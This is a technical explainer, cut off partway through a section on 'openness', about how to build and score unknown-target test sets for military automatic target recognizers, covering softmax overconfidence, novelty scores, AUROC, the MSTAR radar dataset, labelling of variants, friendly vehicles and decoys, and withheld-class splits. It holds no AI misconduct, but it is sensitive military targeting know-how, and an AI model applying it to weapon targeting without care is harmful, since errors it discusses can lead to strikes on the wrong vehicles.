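# Constructing unknown-target test sets for military recognizers

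## How a recognizer accepts or rejects a target

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the use of software to find and name military objects in sensor images. Engineers have worked on it for decades, using radar, infrared sensors and ordinary cameras, mostly to recognize vehicles such as tanks, armoured personnel carriers, self-propelled guns and trucks. A recognizer is a program that assigns each object to one of a fixed set of target types that its developers trained it to name. This set is its library.

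No library covers every vehicle that may pass in front of a sensor. An object of a type outside the library is called an unknown, and the recognizer should reject it, which means giving it no library name. The boundary between an unknown and an odd-looking known vehicle, such as a familiar tank with extra armour, is open to argument. Testers can measure how well a recognizer names T-72 tanks by showing it more T-72s. Rejection is harder to test because somebody has to choose in advance which objects will represent unforeseen ones.

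### From sensor image to label

The basic recognizer in the textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* has two stages. A pre-screener searches the whole image for anything that stands out from its surroundings. A classifier then examines each candidate, rejects clutter and assigns the rest a target category. In radar, according to Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, a full scene may cover a square kilometre or more, while the small cut-out image that reaches the classifier, called a "chip", covers perhaps a few hundred square metres. The chip may contain a tank or a tree. The recognizer often also receives supporting data, such as the aircraft's position and altitude and the time of day. For each detection, it reports a location, one or more labels and an accompanying probability estimate.

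The labels often form a tree. A T-72 is a tank and a tank is a tracked vehicle, so a recognizer can stop partway down and report "tank" when the image is not clear enough to identify the type. Designers can also add an "other" label at any level. At the type level, it would cover every main battle tank missing from the list. Most open research on rejection uses a flat list of types, plus the option of giving no label, instead of a tree.

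### Why a plain classifier names everything

Without that option, a classifier has no way of declining. Most current recognizers are neural networks. For each chip the network computes one raw score per library type, and a function called softmax turns the raw scores z₁ to z_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The softmax outputs are all positive and add up to 1, and the type with the largest output becomes the label. The formula has no term for "none of these". Suppose the library holds a tank, a truck and a personnel carrier, and a chip produces raw scores of 3, 1 and 0. Softmax gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A chip of a farm shed matches all three types badly and produces −7, −9 and −10. Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores, which are the same as before, so the recognizer labels the shed a tank with 84% confidence.

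Ordinary training does not prevent this. Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, attribute the high confidence to training without unknowns, in which the classifier learns boundaries between the known types, so any new object has to fall on some side of them.

A related experiment shows that a network can strongly favor familiar names when its training data has gaps. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types. Thirty types had training images at the viewing angle used in the test, and the other ten had images only at another angle. At the largest difference between the two angles, 45 degrees, the network gave 89.5% of the test images of those ten types the name of one of the other thirty, compared with 75% expected from blind guessing. The experiment tested a missing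 viewing angle rather than a missing vehicle, since all 40 types were in the library, and the published figures count labels without giving their confidence. Still, the gap in the training data led to wrong names, as one would expect from the formula.

### Novelty scores and thresholds

A recognizer that can reject targets adds a check before reporting the classifier's top label. The classifier picks the most probable library type for the chip, as before. The software also computes a novelty score for the chip, which should be low for library types and high for anything else, and compares it with a threshold the developers set beforehand. If the score is above the threshold, the recognizer withholds the label. Otherwise, it reports the label.

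The simplest novelty score is one minus the largest softmax probability, so it is high when the recognizer has low confidence in its top class. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed it for neural networks in general, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still rated it a baseline that is not trivial to beat. The score needs no extra training, but it has the same problem as the farm shed example, and the 2016 paper itself cautioned that softmax probability alone is a misleading guide to confidence.

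Another common score is distance from the training classes in feature space. Just before its last layer the network has boiled the chip down to a list of numbers, its features, and chips of the same type tend to lie close together when one treats those numbers as coordinates. Developers compute the centre of each library type from the training images, and a new chip's novelty score is its distance to the nearest centre. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which discounts differences in directions where the training images themselves vary a lot. With f(x) for the features of chip x, μ_c for the centre of type c and Σ for the covariance of the features, the squared distance is

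score(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

*Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (Lee and Kim, 2024) tests this score, among others, on radar chips, and *Mahalanobis++* (2025) refines it by normalizing the feature vectors first. The shed would now score high if its features were far from every centre, but the training doesn't guarantee that they will be.

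Lookalikes are especially hard to reject with any score of this kind. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) used photographs of birds, aircraft and other everyday subjects. Unknowns close to a known class regularly passed the threshold with high confidence, and a stronger image encoder could make this worse.

Developers have to set the threshold without access to the unknowns that the recognizer will meet. According to Lee and Kim, the general practice is to tune it on a few test samples, and the setting becomes less accurate as more unknowns arrive. In their own trial with ten vehicle types, swapping the five known types with the five unknown ones blurred a previously clean separation between the two groups. A more disciplined method uses only images of known types. Developers take images of library types that they kept out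 of training, sort them by novelty score and place the threshold so that 95% of them fall below it. They then know, before testing any unknowns, that the recognizer will leave one known target in twenty unnamed, as long as the known vehicles in the field look like those in the sample.

### AUROC and the detection rate of unknowns

Published tests measure rejection mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, a tester varies the threshold across its range and plots the share of unknowns the recognizer correctly rejects against the share of knowns it rejects by mistake. AUROC is also the chance that a randomly drawn unknown image gets a higher novelty score than a randomly drawn known one, an interpretation that *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) applies to radar images of vehicles. Guessing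 gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a recognizer in service uses only one. The detection rate of unknowns is the share of unknown images that the recognizer rejects at a stated threshold. It means little without the share of known images accepted at the same threshold, which is customarily 95%. Many papers report the complement, "FPR at 95% TPR", which *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines as the probability that an unknown is accepted as known when 95% of knowns are accepted. An FPR of 30% is therefore a detection rate of 70%. Some papers reverse the convention. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a test suite for anomaly detectors in reinforcement learning, the 95% refers to the anomalies, and the accompanying figure is the share of normal data that sets off a false alarm.

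The two grades can conflict sharply. Here are two invented recognizers, each tested on 20 known and 10 unknown images, with novelty scores between 0 and 100.

| | Recognizer A | Recognizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of known images | 5, 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 21, 23, 24, 26, 28, 30, 31, 33, 35, 80, 90 | 5, 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 17, 18, 20, 21, 23, 24, 26, 28, 30, 31, 33, 35, 36, 39 |
| Scores of unknown images | 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 95 | 11, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 95 |
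| Pairs in which the unknown scores higher | 183 of 200 | 183 of 200 |
| AUROC | 0.915 | 0.915 |
| Threshold that accepts 19 of 20 knowns | 82 | 38 |
| Detection rate of unknowns | 20% | 90% |

Recognizer A's problem is two known vehicles that score 80 and 90, perhaps tanks half hidden under trees. They barely lower the AUROC, because each of the eight unknowns between 40 and 75 still outscores 18 of the 20 knowns. But to accept 19 knowns, the tester has to raise the threshold above 80, and the recognizer then accepts all eight of those unknowns too. A user who could tolerate rejecting two known targets in twenty instead of one could set the threshold at 38 and reject every unknown.

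*Definitions and Performance Measures* notes that two curves with quite different shapes can enclose the same area, and that a curve applies to one test set and does not predict performance on data of a different nature. This second point matters more for rejecting targets than for naming them, since the unknown targets are in the test set only because somebody picked them.

### Radar images and the MSTAR vehicles

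Much of the open evidence on rejection by military recognizers comes from synthetic aperture radar (SAR). A radar sends out its own pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night, and its centimetre-scale waves can image the ground through cloud. Resolving fine detail normally requires a long antenna. NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* gives the example of a satellite radar with a wavelength of about 5 centimetres, which would need an antenna about 4,250 metres long to resolve 10 metres on the ground. SAR avoids this need by combining the echoes that a short antenna collects as it moves along its path.

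In the resulting picture, a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, under a grain called speckle. Its appearance changes with the depression angle (how steeply the radar points down) and the aspect angle (how the vehicle is turned relative to the radar).

The standard public set is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. Wise and colleagues describe its contents. The images have a resolution of one foot and come from two collections with the same radar, one near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995 and one at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. The set contains 17,096 target chips, at depression angles clustered around 15, 17, 30 and 45 degrees, and 100 full scenes of background. A pre-screener extracted 1,160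 target-like pieces of clutter from these scenes, including trees, rocks, buildings, fences, parking lots and occasional vehicles.

The target chips cover 11 types of object. Ten are vehicles: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BTR-60 and BTR-70 personnel carriers, the BRDM-2 scout car, the 2S1 self-propelled howitzer, the ZSU-23/4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. The eleventh, "slicy", is a purpose-built test object. Of the 23 serial numbers, 11 belong to T-72s and three to BMP-2s. Every other type has one, so a recognizer trained on MSTAR's BTR-70 chips is trained on a single BTR-70.

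Researchers usually train a network on the ten vehicles at 17 degrees and test it at 15, with accuracy near 99%. Shaya repeated this with the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 chip blanked out in both training and test, which removed the vehicle and left a thin frame of ground. Accuracy was still 73.3%, where chance is 10%. The background therefore contains information about the vehicle type, and a novelty score computed from the same network may depend on the background as much as on the vehicle.

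Researchers still use MSTAR largely because replacing it would require flying a radar over tanks, which is expensive. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* gives this expense as the likely reason a set more than 20 years old was still the state of the art, and *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) still treats it as a key academic benchmark. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), built to succeed MSTAR, is far larger and covers five kinds of scene, but its 40 vehicle types are all civilian.

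Infrared and visible-light sets also exist. DSIAC, a US defence information centre, distributes an Army collection of mid-wave infrared and visible images of people, foreign military vehicles and civilian vehicles at various ranges. Safaei and colleagues drew eight vehicle classes from it. A newer European set, STORE, is closed to outsiders. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested object detectors on 80 STORE videos. Drones and ground cameras recorded them in France and Norway, and the vehicles shown include T-62 and T-72 tanks. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) used STORE images alongside an in-house set of 18 military vehicle classes, with about 50 images per class compiled from public sources.

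All of these sets contain labeled images of vehicles that someone could obtain or find a photograph of. In the field, a recognizer will also encounter vehicles that are in no data set. What should represent these unanticipated targets in a test?

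## Which objects count as unknown

To score a rejection, a tester needs a labelling rule, written before the test, that determines whether the object counts as unknown. Machine-learning researchers usually base this rule on class labels. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) defines an input as out of distribution, the field's general term for unknown, when no training label could match its true label. If a recognizer's library holds only the T-72, a bulldozer is clearly unknown. But a T-72 with extra armour is unknown only if its true label is the name of its version, T-72AV, rather than "T-72". *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) raises the same difficulty for photo classifiers, asking whether a classifier trained on the class "dog" should treat a sketch of a dog, or a breed missing from the training data, as unknown.

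The choice of which objects count as unknown can change a recognizer's score substantially, even when the recognizer stays the same. Suppose a test has 100 images of ordinary T-72s, 100 of T-72s with extra armour and 100 of bulldozers. The recognizer accepts 95 of the ordinary T-72s and 60 of those with extra armour, and rejects 90 of the bulldozers.

| Label for the up-armoured T-72s | Known images accepted | Unknown images rejected |
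|---|---|---|
| Known | 155 of 200 (77.5%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Unknown | 95 of 100 (95%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |
| Left out of scoring | 95 of 100 (95%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) found a gap of this sort in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. A classifier trained on the 1,000-class version had to reject images from the much larger ImageNet-21K, but some of those images show things that arguably belong to a training class under another name. With the simple softmax score, AUROC was 68.0% on the whole set and 79.5% on subsets further from the training classes, where fewer labels were doubtful. Those subsets also contain easier unknowns, so the 11.5-point difference overstates the effect of doubtful labels.

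### Six kinds of test object

For ground vehicles it helps to separate six kinds of object. The examples below assume a recognizer trained on one plain T-72.

| Kind of object | Example | Usual correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Library type in a new condition | The same T-72 with its turret turned, or from a steeper angle | Accept |
| Near variant | A T-72 with reactive armour | Accept, unless the library names versions |
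| Different military type | A BTR-70 personnel carrier | Depends on the task |
| In-library confuser | A bulldozer that developers used in training as an example to reject | Reject |
| Out-of-library confuser | A truck that appears only in the test | Reject |
| Clutter | A tree, a rock, a fence, a shed | Reject |

Engineers on the MSTAR program called the new conditions in the top row "extended operating conditions". In *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) pointed out that a recognizer that matches images against stored measurements works only in the conditions those measurements cover. If such a recognizer rejects a familiar tank at an unfamiliar angle, most testers would call that a missed target. But the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that, while most researchers care about new labels, some also want software to detect and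 reject changed conditions, because accuracy often drops there. According to the survey, what counts as "out" has to depend on the application.

Radar researchers mostly agree that near variants of a known target count as known and confusers count as unknown. In *SAR classification and confuser and clutter rejection tests on MSTAR ten-class data*, Patnaik and Casasent (2007) treated variants as images to classify, and confusers and clutter as images to reject. Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio (2023), in *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*, added both outliers and target variants to an existing radar set, because a good recognizer has to resist out-of-library confusers and generalize across target types. A developer can meet either demand alone by moving the rejection threshold, but this makes the other harder to meet.

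Whether a confuser is in-library or out-of-library depends on the recognizer's training history, not on the object. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) use the same split in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*. Ross, Bryant and Zelnio (2005), in *A demonstration of the confuser and likelihood modeling benefits for target detection*, gave a radar recognizer models of its targets and some confusers, and of how match scores vary for each. They then tested it on confusers it had no model of. With the threshold set so that 10% of these passed as targets, the share of real targets detected rose from 40% to 65%. Modeling some confusers therefore helped with others, but the recognizer still had trouble with unfamiliar objects, since it missed about a third of its targets at that threshold.

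Whether an object is a confuser or clutter depends more on how it got into the test than on what it is. In the Air Force terminology that *Definitions and Performance Measures* records, a confuser is a target-like object that testers insert on purpose. A truck they park on the range is a confuser, while a truck that happens to be beside a farmhouse in the background is clutter. Under the same terminology, a human operator can pick one or more "assigned targets" from the library for the day's mission. If the operator picks T-72s, the recognizer should reject a T-62, even if the T-62 is also in its library.

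### The rules in AdaptSAPS

AdaptSAPS, the problem set that Wise and colleagues describe, is an example of how a labelling rule is applied. The US Air Force Research Laboratory posted it in August 2003 for research on recognizers that keep learning while in service. The software presents MSTAR chips one at a time. The recognizer reports whether each chip contains a target and how probable that is, but it doesn't have to name the target's type. It then receives the true answer and may learn from it.

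Three of MSTAR's 11 types are always confusers: the D7 bulldozer, the ZIL-131 truck and the SLICY test object. The other eight, all fighting vehicles, always count as targets.

The recommended starting data are far narrower than the target list, with only 72 chips of a single T-72, serial number 132, at a depression angle of 17 degrees, and 72 chips of the most benign clutter. MSTAR has ten other T-72s. Eight are different versions, several carry fuel barrels, and one, number A32, also has reactive armour. The recognizer should accept all ten as targets, as well as the BTR-70, although nothing in the starting data resembles the BTR-70. A recognizer that rejected the BTR-70 as unlike anything in its library would have correctly detected an unknown, but AdaptSAPS would count the rejection as an error because it scores whether the chip holds a target, regardless of whether that target is in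 the library.

The package comes with ten predefined missions of 120 images each.

| Mission | Targets | Confusers | Clutter set | Targets / confusers / clutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Benign | T-72, nominal | None | A | 40 / 0 / 60% |
| 2 Baseline | T-72, extended conditions | SLICY | B | 40 / 10 / 50% |
| 3 Target-rich | T-72, extended conditions | SLICY | B | 60 / 10 / 30% |
| 4 Target-poor | T-72, extended conditions | SLICY | B | 30 / 10 / 60% |
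| 5 Hard clutter | T-72, extended conditions | SLICY | D | 40 / 10 / 50% |
| 6 Confusers | T-72, extended conditions | SLICY, truck, bulldozer | B | 40 / 30 / 30% |
| 7 Tracked targets | Tracked types | SLICY | B | 40 / 10 / 50% |
| 8 Wheeled targets | Combat types | SLICY | B | 40 / 10 / 50% |
| 9 Moderate | Tracked types | SLICY, truck | C | 40 / 20 / 40% |
| 10 Hard | Combat types | SLICY, truck, bulldozer | D | 40 / 30 / 30% |

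The missions use only depression angles of 15 to 17 degrees and exclude turned turrets and open hatches, so "extended conditions" mostly means other versions and other equipment. Clutter set A contains grass and forest canopy. Set B contains edges, such as fences and tree lines, and large man-made surfaces, such as parking lots. Set C contains single natural objects, mainly trees and rocks. Set D contains single man-made objects, including small buildings and some vehicles that count as clutter only because nobody placed them there for the test.

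AdaptSAPS counts both confusers and clutter as non-targets when it computes the area under the curve, so the ratio between them affects the score. A recognizer that rejects all clutter but accepts every confuser would raise a false alarm on one in six non-targets in mission 2 and on one in two in mission 6. In six of the ten missions, the only confuser is SLICY, an object that no army fields. *Definitions and Performance Measures* would exclude calibration targets from scoring, and that rule arguably covers SLICY too.

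The feedback can also change whether a confuser counts as unknown during a mission. The first SLICY chip is out-of-library. Once the feedback identifies it as a non-target, the recognizer can train on that chip, and every later SLICY is in-library.

Twenty years later, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) divided the same vehicles in almost the opposite way in *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition*. Following earlier research, they trained a network on seven types, including the D7 and the ZIL-131, and kept the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72 as unknowns to reject. Their T-72 is number 132, the same tank AdaptSAPS uses to train its recognizers. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* treats all of these as library classes, along with SLICY, which it captions as a "simple geometric-shaped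 static target".

Each of these labellings suits its purpose. Xiao and colleagues wanted to test whether a network can detect types missing from its training data, so any type could serve as the unknown. But a detection rate from their split measures how often the network rejected tanks and troop carriers while identifying bulldozers, which is nearly the opposite of what an AdaptSAPS user wants.

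### Objects that strain the rule

AdaptSAPS treats a T-72 with reactive armour (explosive blocks that burst outward when hit) as a target that a recognizer should accept. A recognizer that names types should call it a T-72. Rejecting it could be right only for a recognizer that names versions and doesn't have this one in its library. The decision generally belongs to the organization that pays for the program, which according to *Definitions and Performance Measures* is responsible for specifying the targets and their taxonomy, or label tree. A wrong rejection leaves a working tank unidentified. Naming it as a version with less armour is a less serious error because the user still knows that a T-72 is there, but the user may choose a weapon that the extra armour defeats.

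A T-72 in friendly service is harder to place in a taxonomy, although it may look the same as an enemy one. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives the enemy T-72 and the NATO T-72 as an example of one vehicle in two categories. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* considers only labels that somebody could assign from the input alone, which usually rules out allegiance. If testers count the friendly tank as unknown, the recognizer has to reject one image and accept a matching one. The sensible answer is "T-72", and commanders then use other information, such as the reported positions of their own units, to decide whose tank it is. If they read the name as "enemy", they may fire on their own side. If developers train the recognizer to withhold the name, it will not name enemy T-72s either.

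Some vehicles have features the sensor can detect that fit two branches of the tree. The BRDM-2 is a scout car, and the SA-9 anti-aircraft missile launcher is mounted on a BRDM chassis, so the SA-9 fits under both scout cars and air-defence units. The SA-19, another air-defence system, comes on tracks or on wheels. Each entry in a taxonomy has a single parent, so whoever draws up the tree has to choose whether to divide vehicles first by function or by running gear.

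For the crew of an aircraft, function matters more. Calling the SA-9 vehicle a scout car would hide a weapon that can shoot them down, while calling a plain scout car an air-defence unit would make them take a detour or waste a missile. A rejection falls between these two errors, because an operator who sees an unnamed vehicle can look again. The funding organization also makes this decision, ideally after asking the crews, though *Definitions and Performance Measures* warns that the organization may not understand the issue well. Some funders supply test data containing vehicles that do not fit their own taxonomy, then complain that the recognizer fails to report obvious targets.

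An inflatable copy of a T-72 raises a different problem because it is designed to be mislabelled. Finabel (2025), a European centre for cooperation between armies, cites US military doctrine that defines a decoy as an imitation "intended to deceive enemy surveillance devices or mislead enemy evaluation". Under the ordinary labelling rule, the inflatable copy is not a tank and the recognizer should reject it. But some users may want to find decoys. ICEYE's *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys* describes an event on decoy detection that the Danish armed forces held with a radar satellite company in June 2026. For users with that aim, the correct answer is "decoy", and a bare rejection loses the information they need. Troops on the ground may instead want a decoy flagged as a threat. Army Recognition's *U.S. Army uses plywood tank decoys in Hawaii* describes units learning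 to treat any armoured-looking shape as a possible threat until they identify it, so "possible tank" would be a good first alert even for a plywood decoy.

A recognizer that accepts a decoy can waste a weapon. The Kyiv Post relays a Czech blogger's account of a $3 million Iskander-M missile spent on an inflatable rocket launcher. But a recognizer tuned to treat every tank as a possible decoy will also reject real ones, and UNITED24 Media's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine* reports that doubt alone slows an opponent's decisions. The user has to weigh these two errors for each application, because there is time to wait for a second image in surveillance but not when a missile is in flight.

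A decoy can be one vehicle disguised as another. In Army Recognition's *US Army uses inflatable decoys of Russian T-72 tank in troop training* (2023), the mock-up sits on a Humvee, an American utility vehicle. "T-72", "Humvee" and "decoy" are all defensible labels that lead to different scores. Testers also need to consider what the sensor could reveal. If a copy gives the same radar image as the tank, a failure to reject it reflects the sensor's limits more than the recognizer's. As a practical solution, *Definitions and Performance Measures* suggests counting detections on decoys separately from those on other objects.

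### What the test plan has to settle

To score a recognizer on unknown objects, a test plan must define how specific the labels are, the correct response to each object, and which cases are excluded from scoring.

Whether an object counts as unknown depends on how specific the recognizer's labels are. If the label is "tank", a T-62 is not an unknown, even if the library contains no T-62s. If the labels name types such as "T-72", the T-62 is an unknown but a T-72B is not. If they name individual versions, the T-72B may be unknown too. A recognizer with a category tree can also give an unfamiliar vehicle a broader name instead of rejecting it. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2026) studies this approach with photographs, mostly of wildlife. It examines cases in which an earlier method answered with a broad category instead of a specific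 class. In 59.2% of these cases, the answer was the right category or a broader one that contained it, and in 39.9% it was exactly one level too broad. A test plan for such a recognizer has to state whether "tracked vehicle" gets full, partial or no credit when the object is an unfamiliar tank.

The correct response may also be more specific than "accept" or "reject". *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) allows a classifier to withhold a name either because the input is too noisy to name accurately or because it comes from outside the known set. The radar study *Combat Identification with Synthetic Aperture Radar, Out-Of-Library Identification, and Non-Declarations* labels an object "out-of-library" if it is unlike anything in the training data, and gives a "non-declaration" if it resembles several library types. A recognizer may have good reason not to name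 a half-hidden T-72, but if the tester records every withheld name as a detected unknown, that tank becomes an error. With a separate column for non-declarations, the tester can count it as neither a detected unknown nor an error.

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) proposes a different rule: a recognizer should reject whatever its model would name wrongly and accept whatever it would name correctly. This settles the argument over the T-72 with reactive armour, which the recognizer should accept if its model would call it a T-72. The rule suits a user who cares only about wrong names. It is awkward for comparing two recognizers, because each would have its own list of images to reject, and testers couldn't draw up the lists before running the software. It also doesn't settle how to treat the friendly T-72 or the decoy, because people disagree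 about the right names for them.

Some objects are better left out of the score. *Definitions and Performance Measures* recommends a "don't care" class, whose detection neither helps nor hurts the recognizer's score. It mentions two candidates, a civilian truck equivalent to a military one and a military vehicle outside the list of targets sought, and the test plan should state whether each belongs in the class. Testers may also choose not to penalize the recognizer on targets that are out of range, mostly hidden or under camouflage netting. *Reframing SAR Target Recognition as Visual Reasoning* (2025) dropped the categories "Other Aircraft" and "Other Ships" from its data set because there was no way to judge whether an answer was correct.

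Testers can also easily improve a result by excluding objects. In the invented test of 300 images, leaving out the up-armoured T-72s gave the best figure in both columns. Testers should therefore list the exclusions before anyone runs the recognizer, and publish the number of excluded images of each kind next to the score.

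## Withholding vehicle classes from training

Testers need images of unknown targets, and the cheapest source is a labelled set that the developers already have. The developers leave some of its classes out of training and use them as the unknowns when they score the recognizer.

In a typical test with MSTAR's ten vehicle types, the tester removes three types from the training images, which the radar took at a depression angle of 17 degrees. The developers train the network on the other seven types and set the rejection threshold using only images of those seven. The tester then runs 15-degree images of all ten types through the recognizer and records how many images of the seven library types it accepts and how many images of the three withheld types it rejects. The test requires no new radar flights or borrowed vehicles, and every image already has a reliable label.

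The withheld types have to be absent from every stage of training, which is harder to guarantee when a network is already pretrained. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, withheld classes of ship, but only from a small classifier that they trained on top of six existing networks. Those networks had already been trained on large collections of satellite or radar images. If a collection included tankers, its network had been trained on images of the "unknown" tanker before the test.

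### Choosing which classes to withhold

There are 120 ways to withhold three of ten vehicle types. A developer who reports only one of these splits can easily pick one that makes the recognizer look better than it is, on purpose or not.

Suppose testers withhold three of ten vehicle types from training, and the recognizer rejects each withheld type at a fixed rate, regardless of which others are withheld: 95% for the easiest type, then 90, 85, 80, 70, 60, 50, 40, 30 and 20%. The average rejection rate over all 120 possible splits is 62%, but it is 90% when the three easiest types are withheld and 30% when the three hardest are. Eleven splits give 80% or more, so a developer who tries a dozen at random has about a 70% chance of finding at least one.

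Actual rejection rates also depend on which types stay in the library. MSTAR has two obvious pairs of related vehicles, the T-62 and T-72 tanks and the BTR-60 and BTR-70 personnel carriers. A withheld BTR-70 should be harder to reject when the library contains the BTR-60 than when the tester withholds both. Of the 120 splits, 88 divide at least one pair, including 24 that divide both. The other 32 keep each pair together and would probably give a better score.

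Researchers mainly choose splits by reusing a fixed one, drawing several at random, or applying a rule. Xiao and colleagues reused a fixed split from Safaei and colleagues, withholding the BMP-2, BTR-70 and T-72. This split divides both pairs, so it is not an easy one. Sharing a split lets readers compare methods on the same images, but it cannot show how much a result depends on which classes are withheld. Xiao and colleagues ran each experiment three times, which shows only the variation between training runs on that split. Over time, methods that happen to suit a popular split are also more likely to be published.

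Research on ordinary photographs usually chooses the withheld classes at random. *Informed Mixing* (Xu, Kao and Keuper, 2025) followed a widely used set of six tests, each of which averages results over five splits. *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images* (2026) suggests how much a developer could gain by reporting only the best split. It tested software that identifies which image generator made a picture, with 17 generators known and ten withheld. The main score combined how well the software named the known generators and how well it rejected the others, with 1 being perfect. The score averaged 0.875 over five random splits, and the best split reached 0.918. A developer who published only that split would have gained 0.043 without improving the software, which is as much as many new methods gain over old ones.

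Five draws can also leave some classes out. In that test, two of the 27 generators were never withheld. There is less reason to sample with MSTAR, because the usual training set for the ten vehicles has only 2,747 chips. Training a network for each of the 120 splits is therefore feasible, and the developer can then publish the full spread of results. Withholding five types would raise the number of splits to 252, of which 100 random draws could cover at most 40%.

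A rule for selecting the withheld classes fixes the choice before anyone sees a result. The simplest rule is to withhold each class in turn, which takes ten training runs for ten types and gives a separate detection rate for each. This always keeps a withheld vehicle's related types in the library, but it never tests several new types together. Other rules select classes by function, as AdaptSAPS does when it treats the truck and the bulldozer as confusers, or rank them by similarity to library types. A developer can still try several rules and report the one with the best results, so the test plan has to specify the rule before the first run.

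### Results on radar images

A rejection score also depends on where the training images come from. Some radar researchers train on synthetic images, computed from models of the vehicles, and test on measured ones (e.g. Inkawhich et al., 2021, *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*). Every test image then differs from the training images, even if its vehicle is known. A novelty score that responds to this difference rises for known and unknown vehicles alike and may separate them less well.

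*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) used a similar arrangement, training networks on synthetic SAMPLE images with added noise and testing them on measured MSTAR images. It measured how much images differed from the training data separately from how well the network could still identify the vehicles. Measured images of two library types at 30 degrees were expected to look strongly unfamiliar, even though the networks had trained on both types. Rejection scores from such tests are therefore a poor guide to how a recognizer trained on measured images would perform.

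Awais and colleagues trained and tested on measured images from two public sets of satellite ship images, FUSARShip, with a resolution of about 1.5 metres, and OpenSARShip, with a resolution of about 20 metres. They took three classes from each set (cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels) and withheld each class in turn. The table gives the AUROC of the best of six networks for the softmax score and for the distance to the nearest class centre, here without the Mahalanobis correction.

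| Ship set | Withheld class | Softmax score | Distance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip | Cargo | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| FUSARShip | Fishing | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| FUSARShip | Tanker | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| OpenSARShip | Cargo | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| OpenSARShip | Fishing | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| OpenSARShip | Tanker | 0.58 | 0.48 |

The distance score detects withheld tankers more easily than any other withheld class in one set, but does no better than guessing on them in the other. A paper that withheld only FUSARShip's tankers could report 0.88, although the six distance figures average 0.67. Even that average is inflated, because each cell shows the result for whichever network did best on the test. In three cells the softmax score falls well below 0.5, so the networks were usually more confident about the withheld ships than about the known ones.

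A recognizer's accuracy on known classes also gives little indication of which missing class it will fail to reject. When Awais and colleagues withheld tankers from FUSARShip, the strongest network averaged only 70.5% accuracy per class on the two remaining classes, the lowest figure for that dataset, yet tankers were the easiest class to detect as unknown. When they withheld cargo ships, the accuracy was 92.6% but the best AUROC was only 0.63. Xiao and colleagues concluded, by contrast, that methods that identify known vehicles more accurately also reject unknown ones better. Both findings can hold because Xiao and colleagues compared different methods on the same classes, while Awais and colleagues changed the classes.

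The fixed-split result is hard to compare with these figures because Xiao and colleagues report accuracy over known and unknown images together, 88.98% for their method. Of their 2,425 test images, 587 show withheld vehicles. If accuracy is the share of all test images handled correctly, a recognizer that named every known vehicle and rejected nothing would score 76%. The 88.98% could come from naming 99% of the known images and rejecting 58% of the unknown ones, or from naming 90% and rejecting 86%, so it doesn't show how well the method rejects unknown vehicles.

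### Openness

Papers often describe the difficulty of a split with a single number called openness:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (target classes + test classes))

Target classes are the ones the recognizer should name, which in these tests are the same as the training classes. Test classes include both the known and the unknown ones. With seven known and three unknown types, there are seven training classes, seven target classes and ten test classes:

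openness = 1 − √(14 / 17) ≈ 0.09

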